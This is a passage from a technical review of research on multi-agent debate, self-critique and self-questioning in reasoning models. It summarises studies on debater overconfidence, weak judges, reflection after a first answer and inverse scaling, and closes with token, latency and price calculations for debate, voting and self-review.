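| Against a copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| With a prompt to consider why the other side could win | 67.0 | 70.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets above 75. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible for rational debaters. That is a slight overstatement, because each side bet before reading its opponent's latest speech, so the two sides had different information. But that difference can't explain why the average bet was so far above 50. The models also became more confident of winning as they read their opponents' arguments.

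The study doesn't establish who won. AI judges disagreed with one another, and sometimes with themselves when they saw the same debate again. This uncertainty doesn't affect the debates between copies of the same model, where neither side had reason to expect an advantage.

Prasad and Nguyen didn't test a model that argued both sides and then judged, so their findings apply only indirectly to a one-model debate. Arguing for every hypothesis might spread the bias evenly, or it might favor the answer the model already preferred, if that answer gets the better-written case. Either way, a score like the 0.96 for the Vatican question shouldn't be read as a 96% chance of being right, and the threshold for answering "uncertain" depends on such scores.

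Li and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts, who scored 100 of the debates by the same criteria. Agreement was high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the experts read the same arguments as the model, so their agreement shows that the scores fit the transcript, which may contain false claims. The poor results without a critic better fit Prasad and Nguyen's finding that a model becomes too sure of its arguments when it writes only supporting ones, and that having to consider the other side reduces the problem.

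### Debates for a separate judge

Some researchers instead use debate to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The judge then has its own knowledge and may learn from the debaters.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterward. When a single copy argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped the judges, but they still ended only modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

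The AI judges began with much higher accuracy, and the effect of debate varied.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges' training data probably included most of the facts, whereas the people hadn't encountered them. They also cite earlier experiments in which debate could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters and could see all the information. A model judging its own debate is in a similar situation.

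In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied problems whose answers a program can check. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Both may then give rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The experiments covered code and logic, and the researchers added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

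The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognizing right and wrong solutions. The columns differ in what the judge reads: the solution alone, the solution with further explanations from its author, the solution with one critique, or a full debate with rebuttals.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | With explanations | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
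| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
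| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

When debate helped, nearly all of the gain came from one critique, and rebuttals added at most a point. On mathematics, every judge did worse when given explanations from the solution's author than when given the solution alone, because the explanations led it to accept wrong answers. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did better with debate than with those explanations, but it did just as well with no arguments as with debate.

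A commenter objected that macro-F1 favors a judge that accepts and rejects equally often, which could make debate look better than it is. In reply, Elasky and colleagues published plain accuracy figures. Compared with the explanations, debate raised accuracy by about 11 points on logic with both pairs of models, and by 7.6 points on code and 2.5 on mathematics with the larger Qwen pair. On code, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the macro-F1 gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly by improving the score without debate.

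Elasky and colleagues conclude from the code and logic results that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. All the debating models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough. In the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs, the critic checked solutions about as well as the judge, and debate did not reliably improve results on code. When a single model plays both roles, the critic is likewise no more capable than the judge, so any advantage has to come from evidence the judge would otherwise have overlooked, as with the forged passages.

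The judge also has to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In debates, the judges from the three pairs that benefited did so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time when it read only the author's explanations, but 31% in a full debate and 16% with a single critique, where it mostly summarized the arguments.

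Even a judge that checks may rely heavily on the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5 35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the problems, since those that mislead a strong critic are probably harder for a weaker judge too.

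## Reasoning models that already question themselves

A reasoning model often questions and corrects itself without being prompted to. Its chain of thought may contain questions it then answers, objections to earlier steps, and fresh starts. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that every frontier model now reasons, and that OpenAI's and Google's models let users choose how much. A debate or a list of sub-questions added from outside therefore has to improve on a model that already does some of this.

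### Conversation in a chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models do well because their chains of thought imitate a conversation between people with different views. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. R1 can be compared closely with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ with Qwen2.5 32B, because each pair shares a base model.

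Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four behaviors in each trace, the reasoning text a model writes. In question-answering, the model asks a question and then resolves it. In a perspective shift, it moves to a different idea or approach. In a conflict of perspectives, it expresses disagreement or makes a correction, as in "Wait, that can't be right". In a reconciliation, it combines conflicting views. Gemini's counts matched a human rater's fairly well, scoring 0.63 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

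Kim and colleagues compared models on the same problems and adjusted for length, since longer traces are more likely to contain any given behavior. R1's traces were still 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain question-answering, 21.3 points more likely to contain a perspective shift, and 19.1 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. QwQ's traces were 34 to 46 points more likely than Qwen2.5's to contain these three behaviors and 29.3 points more likely to contain conflict. On one chemistry problem, R1's trace included the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." V3's trace contained no objections and ended with the wrong answer, "8 is a reasonable estimate".

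This part of the evidence is correlational. Reinforcement learning changed many things about R1 at once, so its higher accuracy may not come from the conversational habits that appeared alongside it. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which these habits account for part of the accuracy advantage, partly by leading R1 to check results and backtrack. But this kind of statistical model relies on an assumed direction of causation and can't test it.

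They also had Gemini divide each trace among distinct speakers and describe their personalities. In the chemistry trace it found five, including a skeptical verifier. On transcripts of real debates without speaker labels, Gemini assigned the text to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that it can separate real speakers, but a reasoning trace has no true speakers to check against, so the five in the chemistry trace are an interpretation.

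### Steering and training experiments

To test causation, Kim and colleagues changed the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained on R1's outputs, while it was writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which split the model's activity into 32,768 separate features. One of these features responds to expressions of surprise or realization, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. Adding it to the model's activity at every token makes such expressions more likely.

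The task was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviors became more common. Randomly chosen features linked to conversation also helped more than randomly chosen features that weren't, but only by about four points.

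This is causal evidence, though for a narrow claim. Repeated attempts work well in Countdown because it is easy to check whether a combination hits the target. Strengthening the feature added almost six checks per trace, and in this game a check such as "this gives 1, not 22" usually ends one attempt and starts another. The two accuracy figures don't control for trace length, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, even though question-answering and conflict became rarer, which suggests that the model's ordinary amount of conversation contributed little on this task.

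The reinforcement learning experiments started from Qwen2.5 3B, a base model with no instruction training. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting 10%, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-answering and conflict also increased. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them, and reconciliation hardly changed. These habits appeared without a direct reward, but that doesn't establish that they raised accuracy.

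Comparing two ways of preparing the model for reinforcement learning gives better evidence. One copy first learned from dialogues between characters and another from single-voice solutions to the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue copy scored about 38% and the other 28%. With Llama 3.2 3B, the scores at step 150 were 40% and 18%. The dialogue copies also learned faster when the task changed to spotting false political headlines. For Qwen, though, the model with no preparation eventually caught up. Dialogue helped these small models learn to reason, which is different from helping a model that can already reason answer a question.

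### Does the format matter?

Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPatterns-21k*, trained models on the formats themselves. They took 21,000 instructions with responses and had GPT-4o write five kinds of thinking to go between each instruction and its response. They then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on each kind. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of an early GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

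| Thinking before the response | Average tokens in training text | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.4% | 44.3% | 53.6% | 68.0% |
| Free monologue | 1,301 | 32.5% | 31.2% | 66.2% | 71.6% |
| Fixed five-step breakdown | 1,218 | 21.9% | 46.7% | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| Self-questioning | 1,393 | 26.4% | 46.6% | 62.8% | 68.1% |
| Self-debate | 1,487 | 25.2% | 42.4% | 50.7% | 70.6% |
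| Self-review | 1,445 | 30.3% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 71.4% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that structured formats help models below 32 billion parameters and that free monologue works across most sizes. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Monologue did best at three of the four sizes, and only the 7B model did clearly better with structure. The five-step breakdown made the 32B model much worse.

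Kim and colleagues and Wen and colleagues use "monologue" differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models learned faster from dialogue than from monologue, but those monologues were straight derivations in one voice. A monologue from one of Wen and colleagues' models includes "Wait, perhaps we could consider it from another angle", which Kim and colleagues would count as a perspective shift. Together, the results favor text in which a model can question itself when it needs to, and give little reason to impose a debate format.

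A dialogue format may help when a prompt contains several unrelated tasks. *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B to reason as a conversation among invented characters, with a new scene for each question. For a physics problem, the model might set up a "Quantum Café" staffed by experts. The researchers then put up to ten questions in one prompt.

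| Questions per prompt | AIME 2024: QwQ | With dialogue | GPQA Diamond: QwQ | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 65.9% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 10 | 26.7% | 37.7% | 45.7% | 52.2% |

The dialogue version did slightly worse on single questions. When given ten at once, it scored 11 points higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, and almost seven points higher on graduate-level science. The ordinary model sometimes answered only the first question or carried a method from one problem into the next. Changing scenes may keep the problems separate. But the dialogue version had also received extra mathematics training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the format contributed. Both models do far better when given the questions one at a time.

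### What happens after the first answer

Reasoning models often keep going after reaching an answer, for instance by recalculating it another way. This resembles self-review, but it happens within the chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it changes the answer.

The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks judged 94% correct. The researchers counted everything between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

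More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check would have been more useful.

Kang and colleagues tried cutting these reflections off. They trained a small model to detect Qwen3 8B's first answer and stop the reasoning there. A second small model predicted from the question alone whether the reasoning should continue to a third answer.

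| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 84.7% | 15,125 | 97.4% | 5,755 |
| Stop at the first answer | 80.9% | 10,601 | 94.4% | 2,912 |
| Stop at the first or third, depending on the question | 81.8% | 11,414 | 96.0% | 3,593 |

Kang and colleagues present losing 2.9 points of accuracy for 24.5% fewer tokens as a good trade, but it looks less attractive measured in errors, because the share of wrong answers rises by about a fifth. On MATH-500, stopping at the first answer halves the tokens but more than doubles the errors. A model that is nearly always right will mostly confirm its answers, but the few it corrects are a large share of the mistakes it would otherwise have made.

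Reflections were more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces at different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth, and kept the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and better corrections for 0.3. Two other models showed the same pattern under reinforcement learning. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1. Training on traces that contained successful corrections didn't make models any better at correcting themselves.

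None of this refutes the idea of a society of thought, because questions and objections raised before the first complete answer don't count as reflections here. Self-questioning may have most of its effect at that earlier stage.

Studies of mid-trace changes of direction are no more encouraging. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such shifts were infrequent and that traces containing them were generally less accurate. Sudden insights that improved the model's chances of answering correctly were rarer still. The lower accuracy is partly to be expected even if shifts help, because models tend to change direction when they are struggling with a problem. *AhaPro* (2026), which tested eleven models on picture puzzles, avoids some of this problem by tracking the state of the reasoning step by step. It found that models sometimes failed because they produced the correct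 answer and then abandoned it.

A good correction partway through the reasoning could prevent some wrong answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how far each step moved a model toward its eventual answer. Only 12.4% of the reasoning model's wrong responses were set on the wrong answer from the start, and the model moved into errors gradually more than twice as often as suddenly. The study also found that a hint in the prompt could make the reasoning nearly irrelevant, with most traces containing no step that durably changed the outcome.

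### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. The simplest task says that you have an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes some irrelevant mathematics or computer code.

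Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. Its traces often included the simple answer, then went back to the distracting details. OpenAI's o3 held up better on the basic version. It had trouble when the question resembled a famous paradox, but did better when more distractions were added, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

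DeepSeek-R1 had the steepest decline, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but Gema and colleagues measured this by sampling five responses to each question and ranking them by length. R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way when they requested longer or shorter reasoning, so a long response may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. o3-mini's results on logic puzzles also hint at this, since its accuracy rose with a larger requested budget but was lower when its responses ran longer unprompted. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task declined under both methods, so the length itself probably did harm there.

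This decline depends on the model having misleading information to reason about. Longer reasoning caused no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. In another task, where models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, a few worked examples in the prompt largely removed the problem.

A theory by Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, suggests why there might be a best length even without distractions. It treats answering as a choice among $N$ possible answers and bounds the chance of error by a quantity that grows as $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ measures how many independent ways the model's internal representation of the text can vary. A chain of thought splits this into $n$ smaller choices with $m$ options each, so that $N = m^n$, and the errors add up:

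$$E_{\text{direct}} \propto N^{2/d}, \qquad E_{\text{steps}} \propto n\,m^{2/d}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 4 and there are 4,096 possible answers.

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 17.0 |

Splitting the problem helps a lot at first, but after about four steps, each additional step adds more risk than it removes. In general, the best number of options per step is $e^{d/2}$, or about 7.4 here. With only four possible answers, the bound is 2.0 for an immediate choice and 2.8 for two steps, so reasoning makes things worse. The theory assumes that a mistake at any step ruins the answer, so it leaves out self-correction, which a longer internal dialogue is supposed to provide. It therefore applies more to breaking a problem down than to checking it.

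### One line of reasoning against five designs

Tran and Kiela tested dialogue added from outside the model on Qwen3 30B, a Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue. Each method had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a single model could use in one call and a group had to share.

In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and a final call combines the results. The subtask design does the same with independent tasks in parallel. The roles design has two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate, two copies of the model answer separately, each criticizes the other's answer and offers a better one, and a judge picks between them. In the ensemble, several copies answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table shows accuracy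 averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
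| Ensemble | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

Debate was the most consistent of the five designs, but from 500 tokens upward its average stayed below the single model's. Its eight-point lead at 100 tokens is mostly an artifact of the Gemini models, for which Google treats the token limit as a guide. Debate led by an average of 13.8 points on those models but only 2.2 on the open models, where the limit held. On FRAMES, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 317 thinking tokens for the debate and 84 for the single model. The reported counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash were similar for both, but the debate's visible reasoning was about four times as long.

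The near-tie at 10,000 tokens is also more favorable to the single model than it looks, because the single model usually stopped well short of that limit. On FRAMES, Qwen alone used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%, while Qwen in a debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%. Debate kept improving at higher limits because it kept using more tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is an exception. Debate beat the plain single model at every token limit, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens, though it again used more tokens.

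The experiment is limited evidence about debate in general, for two reasons. First, Tran and Kiela told the debaters to reason in private and output only their final answers, so neither copy saw the other's argument. In Du and colleagues' protocol, each agent reads the others' full solutions. Second, Tran and Kiela had a judge choose among the ensemble's answers and didn't test a majority vote, which chose better than a model did in Mirzaei's experiments.

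On MuSiQue, the single model and the sequential group often failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, out of 1,175 questions, only the single model was right on 124, only the group on 72, and both on 265. The group's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single model's. This sometimes turned up an answer the single model had missed and sometimes led the group away from the question. Both also sometimes replied incorrectly even though the correct answer appeared in their reasoning. This happened to the group on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, and to the single model on 9 of the 72 that only the group got right. *AhaPro* describes this same failure, and passing messages didn't prevent it.

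### What the data-processing argument leaves out

By Tran and Kiela's data-processing argument, messages $M$ written from a context $C$ can't contain more information about the correct answer than $C$ does. But the argument leaves out the work of extracting that information, because it assumes ideal readers that can work out everything that follows from what they have read, which real models can't do. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97. The number determines its factors, so a message that gives them adds no information in this sense. But a model with few tokens left could still benefit from the message, because it wouldn't have to find the factors itself.

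A real model may therefore gain from a message even when it has the whole context. But when the group and a single model have the same token budget, the tokens the group uses to write that message count toward its total, and the single model could have used them to find the factors in its own chain of thought. The argument doesn't show which of the two would use the tokens better. It shows only that conversation among copies can't create knowledge about the answer that wasn't already in the context or the model's weights.

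It also stops applying when the single model can't make full use of its context. If $\tilde{C}$ is the part it uses effectively, $\tilde{C}$ may not be more informative than $M$. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging Qwen's thinking text before the model wrote its answer. They compared the single model with the sequential group, not with debate, at a limit of 1,000 tokens.

| Damage to the thinking text | Single model | Sequential group |
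|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The group overtook the single model only when heavy damage left the text full of masks or random tokens. Even then, the group was no more accurate than it had been without damage, and it moved ahead because the single model got worse. The procedure also somewhat favors the group, because it damaged the thinking text but not the short results that workers passed to one another. The single model kept its lead when the damage consisted of added sentences, which is the type closest to what a model meets in ordinary use, such as a search that returns irrelevant pages.

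### Prompts for a model that already reasons

If a single model stops thinking too early, a prompt may be enough to keep it going. Tran and Kiela tried prompting for a small internal dialogue in a single call. They asked the model to identify ambiguities in the question, propose at least two interpretations, weigh them, and answer according to the most likely one.

On MuSiQue it helped both Gemini models. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 41.2% to 44.9%, about the same as debate's 44.8%. At 5,000 tokens it reached 45.5%, 1.5 points behind debate, while using about half as many reported thinking tokens. Much of debate's advantage for this model therefore seems to have come from getting it to think more.

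On FRAMES, the same prompt mostly lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60.0% to 45.0% with 500 tokens and from 68.0% to 61.0% with 1,000, and matched its score without the prompt only at 10,000. Listing interpretations probably used up tokens that the model needed to answer the question. The open models gained little or nothing. Qwen lost about two points on MuSiQue even with 10,000 tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score changed by about a point at most with at least 500 tokens. The prompt appears to help when a model would otherwise leave some of its budget unused and the question merits a second look, and to hurt in other cases. Sub-questions written by another model also hurt o3-mini, which lost almost nine points on financial problems in the study by Wang, Sabanis and colleagues.

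An instruction to think step by step is also a poor substitute for trained reasoning. *Compared to What?* (2026) counted security flaws in code that models wrote to configure computer systems. On simple tasks, the instruction reduced the density of flaws by a statistically insignificant 1.3%, while the models' built-in extended thinking reduced it by 13.2%. The median length of that thinking was only 29 tokens. The study didn't test the two together, so it doesn't show whether the instruction helps a model that is already reasoning.

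Groups of reasoning models also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had models take the places of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. The simulated groups reached identical answers more often than the human groups, and more often still with reasoning switched on. When the researchers changed the puzzle's content but kept its logical structure, near-total agreement was usually on a wrong answer, which left the models little to debate.

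Using better models hasn't yet given several lines of reasoning an advantage over one. Tran and Kiela ran five Gemini models on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.7% with one line of reasoning and 30.8% with the sequential design. The scores were 39.9% and 39.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 49.1% and 48.9% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest of the five.

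## What each extra turn costs in tokens and time

In a dialogue, the model writes each turn once and reads it again whenever a later turn needs it in the context. The tokens read can outnumber the tokens written, but a token is cheaper and faster to read than to write. How much a dialogue adds therefore depends on whether it is measured in tokens, money or time.

### Tokens read and written

Let $q$ be the number of tokens in the question and $a$ the number in each draft, critique or answer, assuming these are all the same length. The formulas below leave out the tokens in the instructions. To vote among $N$ answers, the model reads $Nq$ tokens and writes $Na$.

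Self-review with $k$ rounds takes $2k+1$ calls. If the whole history stays in the context, the first call reads only the question, the next reads the question and one earlier piece, and the last reads the question and $2k$ earlier pieces. The totals are

$$\text{written} = (2k+1)\,a, \qquad \text{read} = (2k+1)\,q + (0+1+\dots+2k)\,a = (2k+1)(q+ka).$$

If the model rereads the whole history at each step, the number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. If the program keeps only the latest draft and its critique, the model reads $2q+3a$ tokens in every round, where $q$ is the length of the question and $a$ is the length of each draft or critique. With a 100-token question and 300-token drafts and critiques, the model writes 2,100 tokens over three rounds of review, including the first draft. It reads 7,000 tokens with the whole history and 3,400 with only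 the latest draft and critique.

In a debate among $n$ copies over $r$ rounds, counting the independent first answers as round one, every copy reads the question in every round. From the second round on, it also reads all $n$ answers from the round before:

$$\text{written} = nra, \qquad \text{read} = nrq + n^2(r-1)\,a.$$

The squared term comes from $n$ copies each reading $n$ answers. Voting among $nr$ answers takes just as much writing but only $nrq$ tokens of reading. With the same lengths as before, three copies over three rounds read 6,300 tokens, while voting among nine answers takes 900 tokens of reading. Doubling the number of copies to six doubles the writing but raises the reading to 23,400 tokens.

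### Why rounds add waiting time

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to write its output one token at a time. Each writing step requires the hardware to load all the model's weights from memory. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, estimate the time for each stage from whichever is slower, the arithmetic or the loading. For a long prompt the arithmetic is slower, and for writing it is usually the loading:

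$$\text{time to read } T \text{ tokens} \approx \frac{2PT}{F}, \qquad \text{time per writing step} \approx \frac{Pb}{M}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bytes per parameter, $F$ the number of operations the hardware can perform per second, and $M$ the number of bytes it can load per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

Their main experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to half a byte per parameter, on eight A100 graphics processors. At the hardware's peak speeds, the formulas give 14 microseconds for each token read and 2.8 milliseconds for each writing step. One step can add a token to each of many answers, because they all use the same loaded weights. With fewer than about 200 answers in progress, the arithmetic takes less time than loading the weights, so nine parallel samples take hardly longer than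 one.

Rounds can't share steps in this way, since each needs the finished text of the one before. If $\tau$ is the time per writing step, then, leaving out the small amount of time spent reading,

$$t_{\text{vote}} \approx a\tau, \qquad t_{\text{debate}} \approx ra\tau, \qquad t_{\text{self-review}} \approx (2k+1)\,a\tau.$$

If each piece is 300 tokens long, the vote among nine takes about 0.9 seconds on this hardware, a three-round debate takes 2.6 seconds, and three rounds of self-review take 6 seconds, including reading time. Self-review can therefore take more than twice as long as a debate even when it produces fewer tokens.

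Parallel samples add some waiting time in practice. A vote must wait for its longest answer, a debate must wait for the longest answer in every round, and extra samples may queue on a busy server. The formulas also leave out the stored context that the hardware loads for each answer at every step. That load grows with the transcript, so the estimates somewhat favor debate.

### The price of one example

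For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes, according to the model's product page. Tokens read from a cache cost $0.20 per million. A cache stores the processed opening of a prompt, so that later calls with the same opening don't have to process it again.

Storing the text costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a previous-generation model, priced a five-minute cache at 1.25 times the input price. CloudZero reports that every price on the card has since fallen by 20%, which implies $10 per million tokens stored.

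Suppose a question and its accompanying document total 2,000 tokens, and each piece the model writes is 1,000 tokens long. The cached prices are based on writing each piece of text to the cache once and reading it from there in every later call.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price without cache | Price with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $0.056 | $0.056 |
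| Self-review, one round | 3 | 9,000 | 3,000 | $0.192 | $0.161 |
| Self-review, three rounds | 7 | 35,000 | 7,000 | $0.560 | $0.365 |
| Vote among nine | 9 | 18,000 | 9,000 | $0.504 | $0.383 |
| Debate, three copies and three rounds | 9 | 36,000 | 9,000 | $0.648 | $0.446 |

The debate uses 67% more tokens than the vote but costs only 29% more without a cache and 16% more with one. With as many total tokens as the debate, the vote could include 15 answers. At the same price as the debate, it could include 11 without a cache or 10 with one. Comparing the methods at equal total tokens therefore puts debate at a greater disadvantage than comparing them at equal price.

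The cached price for debate is also a best case, because it requires every copy to get the answers in the same order, so that their prompts begin with the same text. If each copy gets them in a different order, the copies can share only the question, and the debate costs $0.527. One call also has to store the text before the others can use it, which slightly delays calls that would otherwise start together.

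With reasoning models, the price difference can shrink further. Suppose each answer also takes 5,000 thinking tokens, which are billed as output but never read by the other copies. Output then costs $2.16 with either method, and the debate costs 6% more than the vote, even without a cache. But the wait grows, because each copy must generate 6,000 tokens per round instead of 1,000.

Fable's fast mode doubles both prices for up to 2.5 times the speed. In fast mode, the three-round debate would cost about $1.30 without a cache and still take at least 1.2 times as long as the ordinary vote, which costs $0.50. Users who can wait may pay less, since the older rate card halved all prices for batch processing. A vote can go into one batch, but a debate needs a new batch for each round.

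### Measured costs with small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the September 2026 study of 23 small models, measured both accuracy and resource use. It compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine answers, using 100 questions for each task below. The last three columns give the debate's resource use as a multiple of the vote's.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine | Time | Tokens written | All tokens |
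|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 1.34 | 1.18 | 2.34 |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 1.32 | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 1.74 | 0.93 | 3.51 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 1.82 | 1.10 | 3.80 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer where there was room for improvement, but had no advantage over the vote. The only statistically significant difference between the two was on CommonSenseQA, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Averaged over these four tasks and a fifth, writing biographies, debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens. It wrote almost the same number of tokens as the vote but read about ten times as many.

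The formulas above suggest that three rounds should take about three times as long, not 1.6 times. The difference probably arises because the study ran all 100 questions together, which kept the hardware busy with either method. Its figures therefore measure the time to finish the whole batch. Someone running a single question on an otherwise idle machine would see a ratio closer to three.

Most of these rounds were also unnecessary. In a separate test with ten teams of different models, a vote among the first answers scored 84.6%. One exchange raised this to 87.2%, and the score stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% after further exchanges. In the priced example, stopping after one exchange would cut the debate's cost without caching from $0.648 to $0.408.

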